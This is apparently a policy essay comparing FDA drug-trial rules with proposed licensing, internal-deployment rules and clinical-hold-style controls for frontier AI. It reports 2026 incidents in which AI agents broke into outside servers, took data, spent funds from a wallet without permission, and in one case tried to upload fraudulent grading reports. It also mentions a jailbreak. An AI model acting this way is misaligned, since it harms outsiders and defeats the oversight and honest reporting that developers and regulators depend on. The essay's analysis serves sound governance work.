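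The largest of these models had 410 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. Researchers also knew which component to look for, whereas nobody has a list of the components that precede skill at making weapons. If such signals exist for dangerous abilities, a regulator could use them to decide whether a training run should continue, but not whether it should begin.

The evidence is good enough to support a cautious decision about a training run somewhat larger than the last one, with tests along the way, but much too weak to show in advance that a run a hundred times larger would produce a safe model. The forecasting results described here also don't cover dangerous abilities in frontier models, so a regulator that relied on them would be extrapolating from harmless skills.

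### Permission before training in "Certified Safe"

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is the most detailed plan for a gate before training. It gives a hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, power over any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. No model had used that many when Salvador wrote. The developer would need a Training Authorization before training the model and a separate approval before deploying it.

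The application for a Training Authorization has five parts. The developer describes the model's design and training data, and gives a timetable of how much computing power each stage will use. It predicts the model's test results at various points in the run. It sets out its safety measures, which must be adequate for a model somewhat more capable than the one it expects. Finally, it shows that the datacenters are secure enough for the model it plans to train there.

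Reviewers would focus mostly on the predictions. A developer might forecast that halfway through the training run, its model will solve 20 to 30 percent of a set of hacking problems. If the model solved 60 percent, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts and might have to improve its security. In extreme cases, the agency could pause the run. Salvador argues that this gives developers good reason to forecast accurately, since overestimating a model's ability means paying for unneeded precautions and underestimating it risks delays.

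Approval to start training is based partly on forecasts that may be wrong, so the scheme sensibly has the agency check them during training. But those checks work only if the agency has chosen the right tests. A model could stay within its predicted range on every test while acquiring a skill that none of them measured.

Reviewers of the application can ask the developer to leave certain data out of training, which gives them something firmer than a forecast. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) gives two examples from biology. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, excluded viral proteins from its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out the genomes of a broad group of viruses, including those that infect humans, and it poorly predicted how changes would affect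 human viruses.

Further training can undo this kind of precaution. Researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses that were not in its training data. A regulator that approved only the original run would have had no say in the later training, which supports Carpenter and Ezell's suggestion that some later modifications may also need approval.

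Salvador has two main reasons for putting a gate before training. The first is theft, because a model can be stolen before anyone uses it. A 2024 RAND study cited in the proposal found that developers' security was inadequate and that even large investments might not stop a government from stealing a model. The second is enforcement, because a company with a trained model can quietly start using it internally, and Salvador considers this one of the hardest violations to detect.

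A large training run is much harder to hide. At the time, US rules required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for AI training. A cluster exactly that size would take more than 11 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even at full theoretical speed. Few datacenters are large enough, and they are expensive to build and run. The difficulty of hiding a large run may be the best argument for a gate at training, because it holds even if training itself harms nobody. A regulator that knows about every large run also knows which companies have models they could be using in secret.

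The argument from enforcement depends on the threshold, though, and developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing power. Salvador notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a standard test. If training a dangerous model takes less computing power each year, a fixed threshold will eventually miss some dangerous models. Lowering the threshold would bring in more developers, including some whose models are harmless.

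Salvador's Training Authorization comes early in development, when evidence is limited, as the IND does, but it requires explicit approval before training starts, much as the FDA must approve a drug before it is marketed. That is reasonable if a mistake could do great harm, since an overworked agency would otherwise let a dangerous run start by failing to object. Salvador wrongly says each phase of a drug trial needs approval through an IND, but this error hardly affects the proposal, which mainly follows the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft designs.

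*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites Salvador's proposal but describes approval regulation as a stricter requirement that developers present a safety case for release "before development even commences." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could reasonably make such a case for the training run, based on its security and closed computing environment, but could not make a convincing one for releasing a model it had not yet trained. A regulator that insisted on a release case at this stage would be requiring the proof needed for marketing approval before allowing testing, which would in practice ban the run.

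Salvador is less insistent about timing, and suggests that the scheme might at first require approval only before deployment, then add approval before training once models become more attractive to thieves.

### Licences to make or hold a hazard

Drug law sometimes regulates laboratory work. Schedule I is the legal category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin. A researcher studying one of these drugs generally must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, even if the experiments only involve cells in a dish, and must store the drug securely.

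A scientist can test an unfamiliar blood-pressure compound on cells without permission, but needs a registration to do the same experiment with heroin. Heroin is much better understood, but it requires a registration because people want to steal it. The objection that making a compound needs no permission is therefore correct for most compounds, but not for those that are dangerous if stolen. If an AI model's weights are similarly attractive to thieves, the comparison with drugs supports requiring a licence to make and keep them.

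Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA benefits from the work of drug enforcement agencies at several levels of government, which look for unauthorised production of chemicals. An AI regulator would have to find unauthorised training runs without such help, or build a similar system.

Dangerous pathogens are a closer match, because an escaped pathogen can spread far from the laboratory. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) compares frontier AI with the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers certain highly dangerous germs and toxins. Most people who possess, use or transfer one must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks intended to keep it away from bad actors, and submit to inspections. These duties apply for as long as the laboratory keeps the germ, whether or not anybody plans to give it to a person.

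A similar licence would deal with the theft of AI models better than an IND would, but the programme starts from a list of known agents. Officials can list anthrax because they know what it does, but they can't list a model that a developer is about to train, and by the time tests show that it belongs on the list, the developer already has it. A regulator could get around this by licensing the datacenter according to the most capable model that could plausibly be trained there.

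Gain-of-function research raises the same difficulty. Scientists alter a germ in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, so the experiment may create a hazard that is not yet on any list. Reviewers have to decide beforehand, based on the plan and what scientists know about related germs. A regulator reviewing an application to train an AI model is in a very similar position.

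US policy on this research became stricter in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). An executive order that year required agencies to stop funding certain gain-of-function work by foreign organisations and to suspend other dangerous, federally funded work of this kind. The government has since adopted a policy barring federal support for research it defines as dangerous and a framework for overseeing other life-sciences research according to its risk.

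These bans work by withholding federal money. AI companies mostly pay for their own training runs, so a ban on federal support would not stop them. A gate for AI would need a law that applied whoever funded the training. The pathogen comparison is useful for deciding what reviewers should ask about, but the United States has not created a general permission requirement for privately funded pathogen experiments.

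Anderljung and colleagues also mention experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for test flights and operate under special restrictions. The certificate is for flying the aircraft rather than building it, so the comparison seems to support a gate before running a model more than a gate before training it. Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because the developer runs the model while still building it.

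The main risks therefore call for different permissions:

| Risk | Closest comparison | What should need permission |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | Possession of dangerous pathogens or Schedule I drugs | Operating the datacenter, for as long as it holds the weights |
| Training produces a dangerous ability that nobody predicted | Gain-of-function research | The training plan, with checks during the run |
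| The model affects outside computers during reinforcement learning | Work with a germ that could escape the laboratory | The closed environment and the tools available to the model |
| Staff or outsiders rely on a model that nobody understands well | A clinical trial | The first use of the model on work that affects them |

The original argument for an IND-like permission fits only the last of these risks well, and that risk usually arises after training has produced a working model. Before then, a licence to create and hold something dangerous is a better template. Such a licence need not cover all AI training. A developer repeating a run of a familiar size, with familiar data and no outside connections, is much like a chemist making another variant of a known compound. The case for prior approval is strongest when a developer plans a large increase in computing power or gives a model new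 tools during reinforcement learning, because results from earlier models are least likely to apply then.

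## Whether internal testing and internal use resemble a clinical trial

The comparison with a clinical trial gets closer once the developer can run the trained model. Researchers in a trial give people a drug whose effects are uncertain, follow a plan for learning what those effects are, and enrol more people as the evidence improves. The effects of a new AI model are also uncertain, and developers often widen access in steps, from their own staff to selected customers to the public.

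But AI developers can gather evidence without exposing people, as drug researchers cannot, so internal testing and internal use need separate comparisons.

### Matching AI stages to trial phases

Isolated tests resemble animal studies more than they resemble Phase 1, because the maker is looking for harm before anyone depends on the product. They have an advantage over animal studies because staff test the model itself, while toxicologists have to test a drug on another species. However, engineers test the model in a substitute environment, such as an imitation network or a set of practice problems, and it may do something on a real job that it never did there.

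*OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model, then restored limited access in July 2026. By monitoring internal use, the company had found behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. Internal use can therefore produce evidence if someone monitors it.

Employee use is the closest match for Phase 1, since a group near the maker goes first and the maker may learn things that earlier tests could not show. But Phase 1 starts with low doses, whereas employees often start with a version that has fewer safeguards and more permissions than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change experimental code, start training runs or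 direct other AI systems.

A developer could follow the Phase 1 pattern instead. In the first week, 30 engineers might use a model that can read the company's code but not change it. In the third week, 300 engineers might use it, and it could propose changes for a person to approve. It would be allowed to change code without approval only later. At each step, staff would check the model's logs and stop if it had got around a restriction. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends measures that would support such a plan, including tests before internal use and written rules on who may use the model and for what.

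In this plan, the model's permissions matter more than the number of users. One agent that can start training runs may put more at risk than a thousand employees asking a chatbot questions.

Stopping internal use of a model also undoes less than stopping a drug in a trial. A volunteer's body usually clears most of a blood-pressure drug within days of the last dose, but code that the model wrote stays in the company's systems until somebody replaces it.

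A limited release somewhat resembles Phase 2, because selected outsiders with a use for the product try it. But a limited release need not have a control group or a measure of success that researchers chose in advance, and a Phase 2 trial usually has both.

AI models usually go through no equivalent of Phase 3, in which thousands of people take part in controlled studies before a drug goes on sale. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, compares the public beta of ChatGPT to Phase 4, the studies done after a drug has been approved for marketing.

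| AI stage | Closest drug stage | What they share | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | Laboratory and animal studies | The maker looks for harm before people depend on the product | The model itself is under test, but in an artificial setting that may leak |
| Employee use | Phase 1 | A group near the maker goes first | Permissions often start high, and the aim is to get work done |
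| Limited release | Phase 2 or expanded access | Selected outsiders have a use for the product | The developer chooses them, usually without a control group |
| General release | Sale after approval | Anyone who qualifies can get the product | No regulator has decided that the evidence is good enough |

### Claude Mythos Preview and expanded access

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only a small group of partners because, according to MeriTalk, the model could find and potentially exploit software flaws. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Anthropic had been using the model internally since late February. OpenAI also used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch.

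The Mythos release resembles what drug law calls expanded access, in which patients get an unapproved drug as treatment, outside a trial. The FDA must find that the patients have a serious or life-threatening condition and no comparable alternative, that the potential benefit justifies the risk, and that supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials needed for approval. A programme may cover one patient or a large group.

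Both involve an urgent need. A company that maintains widely used software wants to find flaws in it before attackers do, and the model may be the best tool for this. If the company waited for general release, attackers would get the model at the same time.

A patient who takes an unapproved drug bears most of the risk, but if a partner misused Mythos Preview or let someone else obtain it, most of the victims would be outside the arrangement. The benefits would also reach outsiders, since a repaired program protects everyone who uses it. A regulator deciding who gets such a model would therefore need to consider how well each partner could control it, as well as how badly the partner needed it.

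The reasons for restricting access differ too. The FDA keeps an unapproved drug from most patients because it may not work or may hurt them, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of how capable it was. Anthropic also made that choice itself, while a drug company needs the FDA's permission for expanded access.

US rules on new chemicals offer another comparison. According to Stix and colleagues, before trying out a new chemical on a limited market, a manufacturer must show the Environmental Protection Agency that doing so poses no unreasonable risk. The application must give maximums for the amount of the chemical, the number of people who may receive it and the number who may be exposed to it. An AI developer could easily state the first two limits as computing power and number of accounts. The third would be much harder to state, because an agent with internet access can reach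 people who have never heard of it.

### Who the subjects are

FDA rules in the eCFR define a subject as "a human who participates in an investigation," either by receiving the drug or as a control. Researchers know how many subjects they have, exclude people for whom the drug would be too dangerous, and ask the rest for consent.

Employees who use an unreleased model partly fit this description. The company knows who they are and can tell them what they are using. But an employee may find it hard to refuse a tool that the employer wants everyone to use, and one who does refuse is still exposed if a colleague's agent can change their files.

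The chemical rules have a provision for employees that drug law lacks. Stix and colleagues explain that a manufacturer must assess the health risks of a new substance and notify everyone who may come into contact with it, including its own workers, before exposing anyone to it during research. An AI developer could do the same for staff whose work or data a new model can access.

People outside the company are harder to place in the comparison with a clinical trial. The physician's essay lists customers and computer systems as possible equivalents of a trial's subjects, and treats bystanders separately. It describes drug development as having little or no history of harm to people who are not customers. Thalidomide is a partial exception, since the children it harmed had not taken it themselves. Harm to bystanders from AI became a practical problem in 2026.

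In July of that year, OpenAI agents under test broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes the break-in to unreleased models. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real-world systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

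OpenAI then set up a public page of similar cases. By mid-October it listed 19, most of them from May or June, and Forlini reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose most of them until months later. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, during a test on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Forlini does not specify the version, so it is unclear whether customers could use that model at the time. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using internally to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. It is also unclear whether that model had been released.

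The breach of an Australian government portal is unusually well documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was an internal version that the public could not use, and it lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

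Other people affected had even less connection to AI testing. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and requested one page on a Vanderbilt University website tens of thousands of times.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) traces this year's incidents of this kind to "internal deployment", a term that can cover both testing and use. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of evaluation and training runs, which suggests that the agent was not working for an employee. The tests exposed outsiders, though they should not have exposed anyone. None of the cases described here came from a customer using a released product, so a marketing gate alone would not have prevented any of them.

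As with an escape during training, nobody could have asked the teacher or the Australian agency for consent beforehand. Merrell had a list of the doctors who held thalidomide, though it was slow to hand it over, whereas an AI developer has to reconstruct its list from computer logs afterward.

### Research on people who cannot consent

Drug researchers sometimes cannot ask for consent either. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot agree to take an experimental drug, and there may be no time to find a relative. Section 50.24 of the FDA's rules allows emergency research without consent under strict conditions. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. They must stand to benefit directly from the study, and the research must not be feasible any other way.

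Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which the patients will come. They must publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before the study starts, and the results afterwards.

The default rule also changes when the people at risk cannot speak for themselves. Sponsors normally notify the FDA and may begin testing after a waiting period unless the agency objects. For these studies, the sponsor must file a separate IND, even if the drug is already on sale, and cannot begin without "prior written authorization from FDA." The agency has 30 days to answer, but if it misses the deadline, the study still cannot start.

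Outsiders whom an AI agent might harm during a test cannot consent either, so the same reasoning supports requiring written permission before such a test. Applied strictly, though, the emergency exception in section 50.24 would rule out the test, because it requires a prospect of direct benefit to the subjects. A teacher gains nothing directly when an agent edits the class wiki. Society may gain if the test reveals a danger before release, but that would not satisfy the requirement.

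A regulator could drop the condition about direct benefit and keep the procedure. A developer planning a test that might reach outside systems would file a separate application, wait for a written answer, consult the people at risk, and publish its plan and, afterwards, the results. OpenAI already publishes some results on its incidents page, though months late and at its own discretion.

Consultation would be the difficult step, because an agent on the internet could reach almost any connected computer, whereas researchers planning a cardiac arrest trial in one city can hold public meetings there. The developer would therefore have to consult organisations that represent likely victims, such as hospital associations and national cybersecurity agencies. It could tell the public that a test was planned, and whom to call about suspicious activity, without revealing how the test worked.

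OpenAI (2026) describes two tests from the summer of 2026 that show which accidents such a rule would cover. In the first, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents a live internet connection and switched off some safeguards to measure how well they could attack an imitation network. Some agents went beyond the test and used real outside accounts and services. The institute noticed three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. Because it had planned the outside connection, it would have had to apply for permission. But the institute is a government body, so a rule that covered only companies would not have applied to this test.

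The second test was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Irregular, a security firm, told the models they had no connection, but a configuration error gave them one. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website. Irregular would have had no reason to apply for permission, because it believed the test could not reach anybody. A regulator would have to inspect the closed environment to prevent that kind of accident.

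### How often tests reach outsiders

The main objection to such a rule is that most internal tests expose nobody outside the company. In a typical test, the company asks the model questions and scores the answers, or has it repair programs in a closed environment. An expert quoted by Scientific American called the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in "totally normal" and said researchers had been doing it for years.

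OpenAI's figures support the objection. The company found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions" of runs. If the total was only two billion and the 19 published cases were the only failures, fewer than one run in 100 million went wrong. The harm was often limited too. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

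The real rate could be much higher, because the 19 cases are only those that OpenAI found and published, and one case may involve many runs. Even at a rate of one in 100 million, a developer that makes a billion runs a year should expect about ten failures. The average also includes runs that had no route to the outside world.

The objection is a good reason not to require written permission for every test, because developers would probably test less and know less about the models they use. It is a much weaker reason to exempt tests in which an agent has an outside connection, or in which testers have switched off safeguards on an agent that can use real accounts. There may now be fewer such tests. According to Forlini, OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. If the block remains effective, a rule limited to these tests would not affect most of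 the company's testing.

Australia has so far chosen a different approach. Its government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report security incidents quickly. A government review also suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. These measures would give developers a strong reason to be careful, but a developer could still start a risky test without permission.

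### Earning from an unapproved product

A drug company gets very little commercial benefit from a drug during its trials. It may not promote, sell, or test-market the drug, although it may share findings with scientists and the press. It also may not "unduly prolong" a study once the results seem good enough to support a marketing application.

To get the FDA's permission to charge participants, the company must show that the drug might offer a significant advantage over available treatments, that the trial's data would be essential for approval or for an important change to the label, and that the drug is so expensive that the company could not run the trial without charging. It can then recover only direct costs, such as ingredients and shipping, and not research spending. An independent accountant must approve the calculation.

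These rules give a drug company a strong reason to finish its trials and apply for approval, since it cannot profit from selling the drug until it is approved. An AI developer can benefit from a model it never releases. Kwon and Casper cite statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code and that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day.

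Some of this work presumably uses models already on sale, but unreleased models have produced valuable results too. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Under the FDA's rules, publishing such a result would probably count as sharing scientific information, but using it to advertise the model might not. Unlike an unreleased model, a drug in trials can't be used to do research, though its maker may learn something from the trials that helps with the next drug.

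A regulator that controls sales has less influence over a company that can also earn money by using its product internally. In the earlier example of a veto, the company ran a trial because it could expect to earn 12.6 with one and nothing without one. Suppose it can also earn V by keeping the product to itself, and that selling the product would end this advantage because rivals could then use it too. The company earns V if it skips the trial, while running the trial gives it an expected 12.6, plus V in the 66 percent of cases in which the product fails and stays in-house. Skipping the trial therefore earns more when V is greater than 12.6 + 0.66V, which is true when V is above about 37.

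In practice, a company would keep part of its advantage after a release, so V would have to be larger than that. Developers also need revenue from customers to pay for their computers. But developers already face this choice. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for the November report. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest models could be safely released. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

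An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### When internal use begins

A rule about internal use has to specify when that use begins. This is easy in drug law, where a company needs an IND in effect before the first person in a study takes the drug. Kwon and Casper point out that an AI model may move gradually from experiments to work that the company relies on, with no clear moment of "deployment".

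Lawmakers have not solved this problem. As of January 2026, laws in California and New York required large developers to review risk assessments when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally". Every quarter, developers also had to send regulators a confidential summary of the risks of internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, neither law defined "extensively", and regulators had no independent way to check the summaries. A federal bill from 2025 defined deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying noncompliant models would not apply to a model kept in-house.

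A clearer trigger would be the first time a developer gives a model permission to change a system outside its test environment. Someone has to grant that permission, and the company can log when they do. An engineer could still ask the model to repair a copy of a faulty program in a closed environment, but would need an authorization in effect before letting it change the program the company runs. The trigger would not cover a model that staff used only for advice, however much they relied on it.

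The regulator would also need a rule for updates, because an internal model can change every week. Suppose a model's success rate on a set of hacking problems rises by two percentage points a week. A developer might reasonably call each change minor, but after 15 weeks the rate would be 30 points higher. The regulator could catch the cumulative increase by requiring the developer to compare each new version with the last one officials reviewed.

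## What a clinical hold on an AI model would involve

In a filing, a developer describes what it expects to happen. If something else happens, the regulator needs a way to stop the work, which drug law provides through the clinical hold.

An AI hold would need a counterpart to each part of an FDA clinical hold, of which the order to stop is only one. By the time the FDA issues that order, the sponsor has filed a plan and has a duty to report serious harm. The rules also specify in advance the grounds for a hold, who decides, how much has to stop, when the agency must explain its decision and how the work can resume.

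### The parts of a hold

The filing for an AI model would identify the current weights and describe any further training. It would list who will use the model and which tools, accounts and outside systems the model can reach. The developer would explain how its staff will notice trouble and when they will stop without being told to. One example the FDA gives of a bad plan is dosing every volunteer at once with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. A developer would make the same mistake by switching on a new agent for all its engineers at once.

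Several of the FDA's other grounds for a hold also apply to AI models. The equivalent of unqualified investigators is staff who cannot secure the model, and the equivalent of a misleading investigator's brochure is a misleading account of the model's test results. Missing information about risk applies unchanged. The "illness or injury" ground would need more revision because it protects the people in the trial. An AI version would have to cover outsiders, as well as harms that injure nobody, such as a break-in. It would also need a threshold so that not every strange output could justify a hold.

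The AI counterpart of the FDA's division director would be the head of the office that reviewed the developer's filing, since that person already knows the plan and can quickly judge which part to stop.

The scope of a hold is harder to define. An IND lists its studies, so the FDA can name the ones it is stopping. If an AI regulator put a hold on one set of weights, the developer could train the model for another hour and have a different set. So the order would have to cover the named weights and every version the developer makes from them.

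### From filing to restart

Suppose Congress has set up such a system, and a developer that has finished pretraining a model files its plan on 6 January 2027. It wants to continue reinforcement learning and to let 200 engineers use agents built on the model. The agents may change the company's code and download software from approved outside sites. The agency raises no objection, so the work starts on 5 February, 30 days after the filing.

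On 17 March, an agent trying to fix a failed download finds a supplier's password in an old log file. It uses the password to enter the supplier's server and copies some files. Staff notice on 19 March and shut the agent down. On 22 March, day 75, the company reports the incident to the agency and the supplier.

The responsible official calls the next morning. The company offers to block the agents' outside connections. That might have been enough, but the company doesn't know whether other agents have done the same thing. The official imposes a partial hold that day, on the ground that nobody has enough information to assess the risk.

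During the hold, the company must stop further training, because it might reward agents for using stolen passwords. The company also cannot add users. Agents lose access to every system outside the closed test environment, including the company's live code. The 200 engineers may still ask the model for advice, which is more lenient than the rules that usually apply to patients in a trial on hold.

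Staff can continue to analyse the logs and run the model in isolation to reproduce the incident. They can also do security work, such as changing passwords, looking for other intrusions and helping the supplier. If an agent was halfway through repairing a security flaw, the official could let it finish under supervision, much as the FDA can let patients stay on a drug for their own safety.

The official has until 22 April to give full written reasons and sends them on 2 April. In the letter, the official asks the company to search every agent's logs since 5 February, test how often the model uses passwords nobody gave it, and submit a revised plan. Because the hold forbids training, which is the obvious way to rid the model of the habit, the official also lets the company train one separate copy for this purpose, in isolation.

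The company sends a complete response on 26 April, which gives the agency until 26 May to answer. On 21 May the official allows training to resume and lets agents change the company's code again. The agents may reach outside sites only through a filter that blocks passwords, and the company may not add users until it has gone 30 days without another incident. If the agency had missed its deadline, the hold would have stayed in place.

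### Saved runs, stray copies and idle chips

A training run is easier to interrupt than a drug trial. Developers save their runs at regular intervals because hardware fails, and each save contains the weights and the other numbers the algorithm needs to resume. The company in the example could restart from its last save and lose perhaps a few hours of computing. During a two-month gap in a drug trial, patients miss doses and some drop out, which makes the results harder to interpret.

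The company can also return to a version of the model saved before the bad behavior appeared. It can give a saved copy the same task a thousand times, using a simulation of the supplier's server, and count how often the model uses the password. A doctor can't restore a patient to an earlier condition or rerun the same reaction to see how often it occurs.

But each save is also a working model. Anyone with access to it and enough chips can run it during the hold, and cloud providers or partners may also have copies. To enforce the hold, the agency would need a list of the copies, the names of the people who can run them, and records of how the company used its chips. A hold could do nothing about weights the developer had already published.

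If the run used 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle would cost $960,000 a day, or about $57 million over the 59 days of the hold. A 30-day review of the company's response could account for nearly $29 million of that, so an AI agency would be under pressure to work faster than the FDA.

In practice, the company would use the chips for other work, which would make the hold less costly but could also weaken it. If the company used them to train its next model by the same method, that model might develop the same behavior. The official would have to decide whether the hold should cover that model too.

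### How soon a developer has to report

The developer in the example reported the break-in three days after discovering it. Drug sponsors have 15 days to report most serious, unexpected side effects, and 7 days to report fatal or life-threatening ones.

State deadlines for reporting AI incidents are similar or shorter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text on CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports, according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). The governor signed the act's final amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on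 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The AI deadlines apply to a narrow set of events, though. KPMG's comparison of state laws lists, as examples of critical safety incidents, unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

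Drug sponsors have to report worrying results from animal studies even if the drug has not hurt any person. A comparable AI rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not it does any damage.

Deadlines that run from discovery also don't make developers discover breaches sooner. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the June breach by 12 August 2026, so a 15-day limit would have required notice by 27 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August, both well before the company's email of 10 September. But for OpenAI to find the breach sooner, its original filing would have had to commit it to checking its logs on a schedule.

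Drug safety reports go to the agency that can stop the trial. Neither state law creates a similar hold that an incident report could trigger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and argues that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

In June 2026 the US government used export law to impose something close to a clinical hold. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

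Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as requiring a licence "until further notice" before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign person, anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer that night.

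On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is doubtful that either power covers a chatbot. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. One of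 Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

The letter gave the danger of foreign military intelligence as its reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details. The company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

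Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but its claim was specific enough for other researchers to check. The government's side is harder to assess. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The FDA also tries to settle a problem before imposing a hold.

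Officials gave different accounts of what would end the shutdown. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem and the controls would then end. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

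The final terms went beyond that repair. According to DW's summary of Lutnick's 30 June letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. A clinical hold letter, by contrast, lists what is wrong with the studies under one IND.

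| Part of a hold | Fable and Mythos, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prior filing | None required, although the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before release |
| Report of a bad event | It came from another company's researchers |
| Stated ground | A category of risk, without the facts behind it |
| Official with power to stop the work | The Commerce Secretary |
| Scope | Access by foreign persons, which in practice meant all customers |
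| Written reasons | No detailed explanation in the order |
| Route to resumption | A licence application on paper, and private talks in practice |

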